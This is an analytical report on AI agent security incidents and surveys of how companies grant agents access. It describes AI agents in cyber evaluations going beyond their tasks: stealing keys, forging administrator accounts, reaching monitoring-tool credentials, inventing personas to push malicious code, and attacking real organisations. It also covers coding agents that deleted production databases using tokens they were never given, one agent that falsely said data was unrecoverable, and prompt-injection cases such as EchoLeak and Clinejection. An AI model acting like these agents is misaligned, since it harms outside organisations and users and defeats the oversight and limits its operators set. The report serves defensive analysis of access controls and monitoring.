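By then, agents in a separate test had found the stolen key in a part of the service that anyone could read without logging in. They used it to forge new administrator credentials. Stopping them required revoking the key itself and every copy of it, because they could have made another token if the first forged one were deleted.

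OpenAI's responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. During that time, agents read 956 secrets from a cloud credential store, including some belonging to the company's security monitoring tool. They also gained full control of an underlying machine and created a new administrator account, which responders deleted at 00:55 the next day. Access to the monitoring tool's credentials is especially worrying because an intruder might use them to interfere with detection, so the systems being monitored should not be able to reach them.

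The two companies did not immediately realise that they were investigating the same incident. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the breach, OpenAI asked as a customer whether the breach had affected its data. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and contacted the company again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. This match and other evidence connected the two investigations. OpenAI's responders also removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created.

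### Changes to access afterwards

OpenAI removed the package service from the research environment where the tests had run. It now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machine sandboxes and bars that code from reaching the internet, directly or through another service. Two separate layers of network controls enforce these limits, and OpenAI is adding controls to stop a compromised service from changing its own network boundaries. It is also extending its monitoring of identity and access activity across its research systems.

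Hugging Face closed the flaws the agents had used to enter, rebuilt the compromised machines and tightened the rules on which programs its clusters may run. According to noze, it also blocked programs in its clusters from reaching a cloud service that supplies credentials for the machines they run on. This isolation measure protects an identity, because the machine can keep its credential while a compromised program has one fewer way to obtain it.

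Most of the changes at OpenAI concern isolation and monitoring. This makes sense for workloads that may contain hostile code, because the company cannot assume that the software that checks permissions is free of flaws. Narrower roles still matter in other settings. If isolation fails, an intruder can get much further when a credential within reach is too powerful, as was the case with Hugging Face's connector.

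OpenAI has also expanded its automated monitoring of the models' written reasoning. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company improved its detection methods after studying this incident, so the system may give less warning of an attack that looks different.

The new response procedure addresses the decision that let the test continue in June. OpenAI wrote it partly because such behaviour does not always fit its usual safety and security categories. After a severe alert from the reasoning monitor, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. This rule might not have covered the 27 June alert, which came from a network monitoring tool. But a similar rule for network alerts would probably have required the responders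 to stop the test, because they already knew that the activity was real.

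## Incidents in which agents went beyond their task

Twelve days after the intrusion into Hugging Face ended, agents in another hacking test began acting against outsiders. The people running the test had given the agents internet access, so they did not have to escape from anything.

### Internet access for downloading tools

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for hacking exercises. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of those runs, between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in a single run. AISI had switched off the developers' misuse filters, as OpenAI had for its own test.

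That is 9 of the 43 Mythos runs and 1 of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs. The runs were not independent, however, because one agent left accounts and instructions in public that later agents found and used. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to treat the exercise as unsolvable within its intended scope. Agents misbehaved even in some runs where they had everything they needed.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project on GitHub. Like anyone with an account, it could propose a change but not approve one. It invented several people to press for approval, but a human maintainer refused. GitHub's permissions prevented the agent from approving the change itself, but left the decision to a person. AISI acknowledges that several incidents were only narrowly contained and that this depended on human vigilance. Authentication offered little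 protection because a login shows that someone controls an account, but not whether one agent controls several accounts.

Isolation also helped a member of the public who suspected the code was malicious and opened it in a closed environment. The agent briefly gained access to that environment, according to AISI's technical paper (quoted in Willison, 2026). On an ordinary computer, it might have reached the person's files.

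On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious proposal. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended every run and isolated the machines. But the unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier. The test had no live monitoring, which AISI is now setting up.

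The agents needed to download tools from the internet, but they did not need to register accounts, send messages or upload files, so most of the damage they attempted relied on excess access. A simple list of permitted websites could still have let them post to GitHub, which hosts many of the tools an agent might want. To remove the excess access, AISI would have needed a rule that allowed downloads but blocked posts, or a set of tools loaded in advance.

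Willison was most surprised that AISI had no network sandboxing, and found the agents' behaviour "entirely unsurprising" in those conditions. AISI says it had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It already used fine-grained network controls in its other evaluations and is now building them into its cyber ranges. No agent escaped, or tried to escape, the sandbox that separated the agents from AISI's own systems.

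### Four tests with an open route to the internet

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs for similar cases. It reported three incidents on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026). In August, it found a fourth, from January. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers all four and reports that a wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

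Each test asked a Claude model to break into a fictional target and retrieve a piece of hidden information. The prompt described the test environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected to the internet. An outside firm, Irregular, had built the tests, and Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies.

| Model | Access it used against outsiders | What followed |
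|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | A password in a file on another organisation's machine | It gained administrator rights, changed settings and read one person's personal information |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Flaws in a real company's systems | It downloaded user records and, in at least one run, deleted a user account |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Credentials leaked by a security company's scanner | It entered the company's live database |
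| Internal research model | An outside organisation's tokens and passwords | It downloaded files and installed a remote-control script, then stopped when it recognised a real company |

The open internet connection was excess access, since the models did not need it to attack a fictional company. Their activity inside other organisations' systems was unauthorised access. Narrower permissions for the models would have made little difference there, because none of these organisations had given them any permissions.

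Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. This is very likely right, since every victim was outside the test. But the models found an open route out, so the incidents do not show whether full isolation would have contained them, and OpenAI's agents had already broken out of a sealed environment.

The affected organisations could have limited the damage themselves. According to Anthropic, the models in the first three incidents used basic techniques to exploit problems such as weak passwords and services that required no login. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed the activity.

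The security company's scanner is a clearer case for least privilege. Mythos 5 had published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, where anyone can open an account. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but by then 15 outside systems had run it. One was the scanner, whose job was to install new packages and check them for malware. A machine that runs untrusted code should not hold credentials for a live database. If the scanner had to store its results in that database, a credential that could only add new results would plausibly have protected the rest of the data.

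It is less clear whether all four models were overreaching. They were told to carry out an attack but not which systems were off limits. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that the exercise included it, which looks partly like an honest mistake. Mythos 5's conduct is harder to excuse because, early on, it reasoned that publishing its package on the real internet would be wrong, then decided that the internet it could see was probably simulated. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September, it had concluded that the models had also been reckless and biased in how they read the evidence.

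### Instructions compared with enforced limits

Anthropic replayed parts of the incidents with small changes to test whether clearer instructions would have helped. In one experiment, it reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. Without the reminder, the model never stopped. It stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next step, but in only 40% when it had taken three more steps since the reminder. Unlike a firewall rule, the reminder became less effective as the model kept working.

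Opus 4.7 responded more to signs that it lacked permission than to signs that its target was real. In the unmodified replays, it continued to interact with the real company's site about 69% of the time. Adding a record showing a business several years old barely changed the rate. A notice from the site saying access was not permitted reduced it to about 23%, and most of the remaining interaction was reading. An explicit ban from the operator reduced the rate to zero.

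These results support stating an agent's limits clearly, which takes almost no effort, but they do not show that a company can rely on such statements, especially on long tasks. The research model stopped on its own when it recognised a real company, but it did so in only 5.5% of replays from that point. In a later simulation of a test with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

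A working way to quit might have prevented some of the harm. The early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable, so it could no longer complete the task. It tried to quit eight times, but the command failed because of another misconfiguration. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run with an option to end a broken task without penalty, the model used that option every time, within four steps of finding that its target was down.

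Anthropic also checked whether its newer monitoring would have caught the first three incidents. Its live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught this kind of behaviour. A separate monitor that reviews the models' written reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated.

Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks outside testers to block internet access by default, check the isolation before every evaluation, and keep the keys for calling the model outside the sandbox. Testers must also confirm that each exercise has a solution and tell the model what it may not do. If a test needs internet access, Anthropic and the tester will decide together whether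 they can reliably stop a run that goes out of scope.

### A token for managing web domains

Agents in ordinary business use can often reach a working credential without breaking into anything. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental businesses use to manage reservations. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* gives the founder's account.

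The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in PocketOS's staging environment, where changes are tested before customers see them. After a credentials problem, it decided to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It looked for a token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed the agent to delete the production database, which took nine seconds.

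Nobody had given the agent this token, so using it was unauthorised access. The token also granted far more permissions than domain management requires, which is why the damage was so great. Hugging Face's connector account had the same two problems.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether a narrower token was available. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens had no scopes and that every one was "effectively root", with full control. Abdelwahab, replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment. But he concedes that the token creation process did not make this choice obvious, and that the easiest route produced a token with too much access.

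A token limited to staging would have stopped this deletion, but it might not have been useful to Crane, since the domains that customers visit usually belong to the production system. Crane needed a token that could only edit domains. The limits Abdelwahab describes restrict where a token works but not what it can do there, so a token for managing production domains might still have been able to delete the production database. Railway did offer finer permissions through OAuth, but it designed that option for outside apps acting on a user's behalf.

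Isolation could also have helped by keeping the agent away from files it did not need. Cursor's instructions and PocketOS's own project rules prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them, but they did not prevent the deletion. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken, though a model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of why it acted.

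The backups were in the same volume as the data and seemed to have disappeared with it. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy, and the next morning customers arrived at rental companies to find their bookings missing. Railway later recovered all the data. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps disaster backups elsewhere, and that the deletion had made PocketOS's ordinary backups look unavailable.

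Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website already had 48 hours to undo it, but programs using its API did not. A week after the incident, Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced the same 48-hour delay for programs. The delay protects volumes regardless of which token an agent uses or why it deletes them. It also lets Railway keep a delete function that legitimate programs need.

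### Agents with access to live systems

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit, a platform for building software from written instructions, deleted investor Jason Lemkin's database of executive contacts. Lemkin had spent nine days building an app with the agent and kept the app and its database on Replit, according to a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. The agent apparently used the platform's access to Lemkin's project, and none of the published accounts mentions a stolen or forgotten credential.

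Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change the software, but the freeze was only an instruction and didn't change the database's permissions. The agent could still change the live database. It had probably needed some of that access while building the app, but the access was excessive during the freeze.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable". Fortune (2025) reports that the company began automatically separating development databases from live ones and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not make changes. With separate databases, the agent could have destroyed test data but not Lemkin's live records. If a task required the live database, someone would still have to give the agent access to it.

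The data survived because Replit had backups. The agent told Lemkin that the database could not be restored, but he later posted that "the rollback did work" (LatestLY, 2025). Masad described it as a one-click restore, according to The Stack. A user who had believed the agent might have given up on recoverable data, so recovery instructions need to come from the platform, not the agent that caused the problem.

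Amazon had a smaller incident in December 2025 involving its coding agent, Kiro. The Financial Times reported that Kiro chose to "delete and re-create the environment" it was working on, according to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*. Amazon instead blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. The interruption affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions.

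Both explanations involve excessive permissions. In the Financial Times article *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, employees said Amazon's AI tools received the same permissions as the person operating them. Amazon told the newspaper that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". A narrower role would probably have prevented the interruption, whether the engineer or Kiro chose the action. An agent that can decide to delete an environment gives a company more reason to correct this kind of mistake, even though Amazon is right that it is an old one. Amazon now requires a second person to review access to production systems.

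Backups matter most when an agent's job includes deleting things. In October 2026, an agent reportedly deleted the finished edit of a season of the Swedish version of *The Challenge*, a television competition, weeks before its release. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* bases its account of the agent's role on anonymous sources cited by the newspaper Aftonbladet. The agent had access to the production server, and the backup system failed. The raw footage survived, but the editors had to cut the whole season again. TV4, the broadcaster, investigated and blamed "the human factor".

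Nobody has reported what the agent was supposed to be doing. If its job was to clear out old files, it needed permission to delete some of them, and a server-wide rule would have allowed it to delete the finished season too. Making finished episodes read-only would have removed that excess access. A tested backup that the agent could not change would have protected the edit even if the permissions were wrong.

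### An exposure through an employee's access

An agent can also cause a breach without having access to the exposed data. In March 2026, a Meta engineer asked a technical question on an internal forum, and a colleague used an agent to analyse it. The agent posted an answer without permission. The engineer who had asked the question followed its advice and exposed large amounts of company and user data to engineers who were not authorised to see it. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, which draws on reporting by The Information, says the exposure lasted more than two hours. Meta gave the incident the second-highest rating on its internal severity scale.

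If the colleague wanted only an analysis, the agent did not need permission to post on the forum. Without it, the colleague could have read the answer first, but might still have passed on the bad advice. The engineer's own access caused the exposure, and engineers who maintain such systems may well need that access. Requiring a second person to approve any change to who can see user data would have been a better safeguard, because it would apply whether an agent or a colleague suggested the change. Backups would not have helped, because they cannot undo a disclosure.

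## Incidents in which attackers used a company's agent or its credentials

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange. Nine days earlier, they had used one of the company's AI tools to help take over two engineers' computers. The FBI blames a North Korean group called TraderTraitor, and North Korea denies it. Binance published preliminary findings on 3 November, which outside experts have yet to review, according to Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026).

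### From a job interview to the wallets

The attack began in June, when an engineer on the team that runs Binance's wallets downloaded a developer tool that the hackers had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials, according to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026). But the hackers had already learned who worked on the wallets, and they still had that information after the credentials were changed.

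In September, a second engineer went through a fake recruitment process and ran a malicious coding test on a work computer. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the computer's security software missed it. On 20 October, the hackers used that computer and the AI tool to compromise two wallet engineers' computers. One of these held a token for deploying containers, which are packaged programs that run on a company's servers.

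On 29 October, the hackers logged on to the other wallet engineer's computer, used the stolen credentials and deployed their own container. From there they reached the internal service that signs wallet transactions. The first transfers moved 233.46 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP in four minutes.

Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the next day, says the company found no evidence that any wallet's private key had leaked. Protecting the keys did not stop the hackers, because the signing service accepted requests from their container.

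An alert about large transfers prompted Binance to suspend withdrawals, but the hackers had created authorisations that worked outside the withdrawal system. Binance had to develop a new procedure to revoke them. Radar Digital puts the last unauthorised transfer at 23:56 UTC and the revocation for one wallet at 00:10, about four hours after the theft began.

By 3 November, Binance and its partners had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion. The company promised to cover customers' losses, and on 26 November it said it had restored withdrawals, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Reopens Cryptocurrency Withdrawals After October Security Incident* (2026).

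### What the AI tool contributed

The tool played a part in only one step, the hackers' move from one engineer's computer to two others. They reached the wallets nine days later, with an engineer's stolen credentials. The opening of *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) overstates the tool's role by describing it as the means of taking control of the wallets.

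News accounts of Binance's report do not explain what the tool was permitted to do or how the hackers misused it. The hackers may have hijacked it with hidden instructions, or they may have given it orders from the compromised computer, in which case it would have been operating normally for someone who appeared to be an employee. Binance's phrase "compromised internal AI tooling" could describe either. It is also unclear whether the tool chose its own steps, so it may not have been an AI agent in the sense used here.

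Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, considers the AI tool the only new element of the Binance hack. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he lists the other steps, including a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission, and says that "none of it required a model". This is mostly convincing, since thieves used all of those methods long before companies had AI tools. But Binance describes the hackers' method of authorising transactions as advanced, and that method slowed the response.

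Segal's point about the deployment permission matters more for access controls. An engineer who maintains wallet systems may well need to deploy containers, but there is less reason for one person's token to be enough to put a new program within reach of the signing service. Requiring a second engineer to approve such a deployment would plausibly have stopped the theft, unless the hackers could have approved it from the other computer they controlled.

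The stolen credentials also still worked nine days after the hackers compromised the machine that held them. As at Hugging Face, making the token expire sooner or requiring a private key to use it would have been only a partial defence while the hackers controlled that machine.

Binance has rebuilt the AI tool and its access controls. If one engineer could use the tool to change a colleague's computer, it probably had access that most requests did not need. But that access may have been its purpose if it was a tool for administering staff computers. Nobody outside Binance knows what the tool was for, so outsiders cannot tell whether least privilege would have stopped this step.

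### Tokens stolen from a chat agent

The 2025 theft from Drift is easier to interpret because the thieves did not need to influence a model. Drift is a chat agent, owned by the software company Salesloft, that answers visitors on companies' websites and passes sales leads to other systems. To do this, it held OAuth tokens for those companies' accounts at Salesforce, a service that stores customer records.

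*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2025) found that attackers used these tokens from 8 August until at least 18 August. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens on 20 August, 12 days after the first known use. Google estimated that the theft might have affected more than 700 organisations. Salesloft later reported that the attackers had access to its GitHub account between March and June, then took the tokens from Drift's cloud environment.

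Salesforce's checks worked as designed, since each request came with a valid token that covered the records requested. The extent of the loss depended on what each customer had let Drift read. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, lost the full text of old support requests to the attackers. A chat agent that handles sales leads needs names and contact details, but it does not obviously need that text.

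Customers often paste passwords and keys into support requests, and Google concluded that the attackers were mainly looking for these. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text, replaced them all, and saw no sign of misuse. The full damage is hard to measure because each stolen key could give access to another system.

Okta, a customer that sells login software, reported that the attackers tried to use a stolen token against its Salesforce account and failed because Okta accepted connections only from approved network addresses. The token was still valid. This is good evidence for checking where a request comes from as well as which token it carries. The restriction required no knowledge of the attack and worked while other customers were losing data through the same product.

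Tying each token to a private key might have given every customer the same protection, depending on where Salesloft kept the keys. If the keys had been in the same cloud environment as the tokens, the attackers could probably have taken both. Shortening the tokens' lifetime would have had a similar weakness, because OAuth commonly pairs a short-lived token with a longer-lived one used to get replacements, and Drift's tokens included both kinds.

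### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a person's emails, files and chats, had a flaw that let an outsider extract some of that material by sending the person an email. The recipient did not have to click on anything. Aim Labs, a security research team, found the flaw, which Microsoft rated critical, and described it in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'* (2025).

No one has reported a real attack that used EchoLeak. Microsoft said that it had affected no customers, and the only known leaks were the researchers' demonstrations. Microsoft repaired Copilot on its own servers, so customers did not have to install anything. According to Aim, the repair took about five months from Aim's first report. Microsoft had no stolen credential to revoke in the meantime.

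Copilot had the same access as the person using it, and the attack used that access. The permission checks worked throughout, so Copilot could not read a file that its user could not open. The defences that failed were a filter meant to recognise injected instructions and a set of restrictions on where Copilot's answers could send data. These restrictions are closer to isolation than to permissions, and repairing them protects against an injection that the filter misses.

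Narrower access would have reduced the possible loss but not eliminated it. Copilot does not need to read contracts to answer a question about next week's meetings, so most of its access was unnecessary for any one question. But Copilot is useful largely because people do not have to tell it where to look. Limiting it to a few folders would make it less useful, and a hijacked Copilot could still leak whatever was in those folders.

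### A hijacked agent and a publishing token

In a February 2026 case, attackers combined hijacking with token theft. Cline, which makes a coding agent, used a separate agent to sort bug reports filed on GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and the agent that read the reports could also run commands.

Adnan Khan, a security researcher, showed in *Clinejection* (2026) that an attacker could hijack this sorting agent through a bug report and then steal the credentials Cline used to publish its software. The agent did not hold those credentials, but its work was too weakly isolated from Cline's publishing process to keep an attacker from reaching them. Khan published the findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the agent the same day.

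Cline also replaced credentials, but it left one publishing token working. On 17 February, someone used it to release an altered version of Cline's command-line program, which installed a different AI agent on users' computers. People downloaded this version about 4,000 times in the roughly eight hours before Cline withdrew it and revoked the token. The added agent was not itself malicious, so the release did little damage compared with what a hostile one could have done. According to Khan, another person had found the flaw and used it to steal the token.

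The agent needed only to read and label bug reports to sort them, so its permission to run commands was probably excess access. Removing that permission would have been the simplest fix. Using the publishing token was unauthorised access. Existing controls could have dealt with both problems. Cline has since stopped publishing with a stored token, and its publishing process now proves its identity for each release.

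### Outside agents against ordinary controls

In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral targeted Anthropic's business systems with its own AI agents rather than Anthropic's. Cathedral said its agents got in in under 12 hours. They entered through third-party software and reached salary records and internal messages, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026).

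Anthropic confirmed an intrusion but called it limited. It said the agents exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights (the files that make up a trained model), source code or conversations with Claude. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of Anthropic's bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed the standards for security research.

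Both companies have an interest in how serious the incident sounds, since Cathedral sells security and Anthropic sells a product that businesses must trust. Their accounts are partly compatible, because a company can lose sensitive salary records and staff messages while its most valuable files stay safe. The controls on Anthropic's business systems failed, but if Anthropic is right, the separation between those systems and its models held.

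Cathedral's agents used only unauthorised access, so no rule about how companies should set up their own agents would have applied. The relevant defences are the same ones that companies use against human intruders. The main difference between these agents and a human intruder may be speed. The agents that attacked Hugging Face spread about as quickly as Cathedral's, and a company that reviews its alerts the next morning would be too late to stop either attack.

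### Stolen tokens and hijacked agents compared

| Case | Access held | Access used | Time until someone cut it off | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binance | AI tool: not disclosed. Engineer's token: deploying containers | Two engineers' computers, then the signing service | About four hours after the first transfer, for one wallet | About $6.3 billion taken, of which $2.85 billion frozen or intercepted |
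| Drift | Customers' Salesforce records | The same records, including support requests | 12 days after the first known use | Data from possibly more than 700 organisations |
| EchoLeak | Everything the user could read through Copilot | The same, in demonstrations | No credential to revoke; about five months to repair | None known |
| Cline | Reading bug reports and running commands | A publishing token the agent was never given | Eight days after the public warning | About 4,000 downloads of an altered program |

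Defenders can detect token theft by checking network addresses or requiring a private key, because the thief is usually on a different computer from the agent. Such a check worked for Okta. Revoking the token also ends the theft, at least until the thief finds another one. Drift's customers lost data for days because most of them lacked such checks and nobody revoked the tokens sooner, although the technology for both already existed.

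None of these controls would have prevented EchoLeak. The request came from the real Copilot, running on Microsoft's servers and acting for a user who was entitled to the data. A private key would have confirmed that the request was genuine. Logs would have shown Copilot reading its user's email, as it routinely does. Revoking Copilot's access would have stopped a leak in progress, but the malicious email would still have been in the inbox when access was restored.

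Narrower permissions and limits on where an agent can send data both work against hijacking, and narrower permissions also reduce the damage from a stolen token. A company that can afford only one improvement should therefore probably narrow permissions, even though token checks are more certain to stop the attack they are designed for.

Attackers move between the two methods. At Cline, hijacking an agent led to a stolen token. At Binance, a compromised computer gave the hackers access to an AI tool, which helped them reach another engineer's token. The largest losses in these four cases came from stolen credentials, but that is weak evidence that hijacking is less dangerous. Companies are more likely to miss a successful hijacking, because it can look like an agent doing its ordinary work, whereas stolen credentials leave traces that investigators know how to look for.

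## What surveys show about the access agents are given

Published incidents come only from companies where something went wrong. To learn how companies in general set agents' permissions, researchers mostly survey IT and security staff. Companies that sell identity or security products paid for most of the surveys below, and some helped write the questions. These sponsors stood to gain from answers that made their products look necessary.

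### Whose permissions agents use

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry association, surveyed 228 IT and security professionals online in January 2026. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for the survey and co-wrote the questionnaire. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports that 52% of organisations ran agents under an application's identity, 43% under a shared service account and 31% under a person's identity. Only 36% gave agents their own identities, which official guidance recommends. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

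Respondents also reported how their organisations typically determine what an agent may access. Only 18% said they used the agent's own permissions, while 25% relied on predefined rules, 23% on the permissions of the person making the request and 11% on a shared account. Another 16% did not know. Delegation standards also start from the person's permissions, so the practice is not careless in itself, but the company then has to narrow them.

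In the same survey, 74% agreed that agents often receive more access than they need, though most of them agreed only "somewhat". A survey of 202 respondents by the research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) seems to contradict this. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that 94% of them were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed. The alliance asked about agents in general and EMA asked about the respondents' own, which may explain much of the difference.

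The EMA respondents' confidence is hard to justify, because only 32.7% said they gave agents least-privilege access. Even if all of them were confident, at least another 61% of respondents were confident without reporting that they did this. Cequence, which sells security for applications and agents, sponsored the survey. According to TechInformed, all the respondents worked at organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating agents.

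Cybersecurity Insiders' *2026 AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026), based on a survey of 1,253 people and published by the security company Netskope, found that agents had write access to collaboration tools at 53% of organisations, email at 40% and code repositories at 25%. At 8%, they had write access to the identity provider, the system that manages accounts and logins. This access is the most worrying, because an agent that has it may be able to grant new permissions to itself or to another account.

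### Who approves agents' actions, and who can audit them

In October 2026, Illumio, which sells software for dividing up company networks, published a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in 10 markets. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 70% now let AI make and act on decisions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier. Only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent took.

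A company could truthfully have said yes after dropping one approval step from one minor task, so the 70% does not mean that most companies let agents act freely. Between 21% and 51% of all the companies had dropped approvals without being able to audit everything, and the two percentages do not allow a more exact figure.

Another October survey, for the network-monitoring company Riverbed, found that 77% require human approval, according to The Agile Brand Guide's *New Riverbed Global Survey Finds Agentic AI is Reshaping IT* (2026). Both findings can be true, because a company might require approval for payments but not for restarting a server. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, more usefully asked about the extent of human approval. In its *AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape*, 36% said that people approve most AI actions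 in advance, and 20% did not know how their organisation oversees AI decisions.

Answers about auditing also depend on the wording of the question. In Illumio's survey, 84% of respondents said they had visibility into how AI accessed their data and systems, but only 49% said they could audit every action. In EMA's survey, just over 46% could not easily produce a complete record of one agent's activity over the previous 30 days, which an investigator might request.

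### Registers and traceability

The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) also surveyed 285 IT and security professionals in September and October 2025. Strata, another identity company, paid for the survey and co-wrote the questionnaire. Only 21% of organisations kept a real-time register of their agents, and 28% could reliably trace agents' actions "to a human or system" in every environment.

The second figure may include respondents who can trace some actions only to an automatic scheduler, not to a responsible person. The share that can always find a person is therefore at most 28%, and probably lower. The figure is easy to misreport as the share that can trace actions to a human sponsor, and the Cloud Security Alliance's *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) itself moves from the survey's wording to a remark about human sponsors.

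According to the same post, another 32% of organisations had a register of agents that did not update in real time, bringing the total with a register to 53%. Another 46% could trace agents' actions in some environments but not all. In EMA's survey, published about six months later, 47% lacked a reliable inventory of their agents, so about 53% had one, a similar share to the earlier survey.

Traceability looked much better in the alliance's survey for Aembit, where 69% of respondents agreed that they could trace an agent's actions to their context or initiator, though only 25% strongly agreed. Respondents could agree even if tracing did not work everywhere.

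A company cannot revoke a credential it does not know about, so a register of agents is useful even though it does not restrict them. EMA's respondents had paused indefinitely or discontinued about 30% of their agent pilots, but many of those agents kept their credentials and their access to live systems, all of which is excess access.

### What the surveys count as an incident

Several other surveys asked about incidents, including Teleport's *The 2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026), Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026) and a Cloud Security Alliance survey for Token Security. The Australian news agency AAP carried the results of an Economist Enterprise study supported by Rubrik, a data-recovery company.

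| Sponsor | Who answered | What counted | Share of organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Okta | 292 executives | An AI-related incident or close call | 58% |
| Teleport | 205 infrastructure security leaders, December 2025 | A confirmed or suspected AI-related incident | 59% |
| Token Security | 418 IT and security professionals, January 2026 | An agent-related incident | 65% |
| Cequence | 202 technology and security leaders | An agent acting outside its scope, including near misses | 65% |
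| Illumio | 1,100 IT and security decision-makers | An AI-related security issue or warning sign | 76% |
| Rubrik | More than 800 business decision-makers | A "disruptive" agent-related incident | 98% |

Stricter definitions give much lower rates. Only 35% of Teleport's respondents had confirmed an incident, and only 29% of Cequence's reported a measurable effect on their organisation. *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports results from Illumio's survey. Of the problems it lists, the most common, at 35% of organisations, was an AI recommendation that would have created a security risk if followed, which need not have involved any permissions. At 24% of organisations, AI had accessed data it should not have reached.

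A separate Cloud Security Alliance survey for the agent-security company Zenity collected 445 responses in September and November 2025. Only 8% of respondents said that agents never exceed their intended permissions. Some agents that exceeded them may have bypassed the controls. Others may have used permissions that the organization deploying them had granted unintentionally, in which case the controls worked as configured.

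### Whether narrower access goes with fewer incidents

The claim that static credentials (passwords, API keys and long-lived tokens) are associated with more incidents comes from Teleport, which sells identity systems for companies' infrastructure. Teleport commissioned Eleven Market Research to interview 205 security leaders by telephone, across seven industries and at organisations with at least 500 employees.

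| Groups compared | Incident rates | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy and light users of static credentials | 67% and 47% | 20 points | 1.43 |
| Broad and narrow access for AI systems | 76% and 17% | 59 points | 4.47 |
| Confident in their AI deployment, and neutral or not confident | 72% and 33% | 39 points | 2.18 |
| Financial services and media companies | 84% and 36% | 48 points | 2.33 |

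Teleport's incident rates, 76% for organisations that gave agents broad access and 17% for the rest, appear to include suspected incidents. Teleport put about 70% of organisations in the broad-access group, so the overall rate would be about 58%. That is close to the 59% of organisations that had confirmed or suspected an incident, and far above the 35% that had confirmed one.

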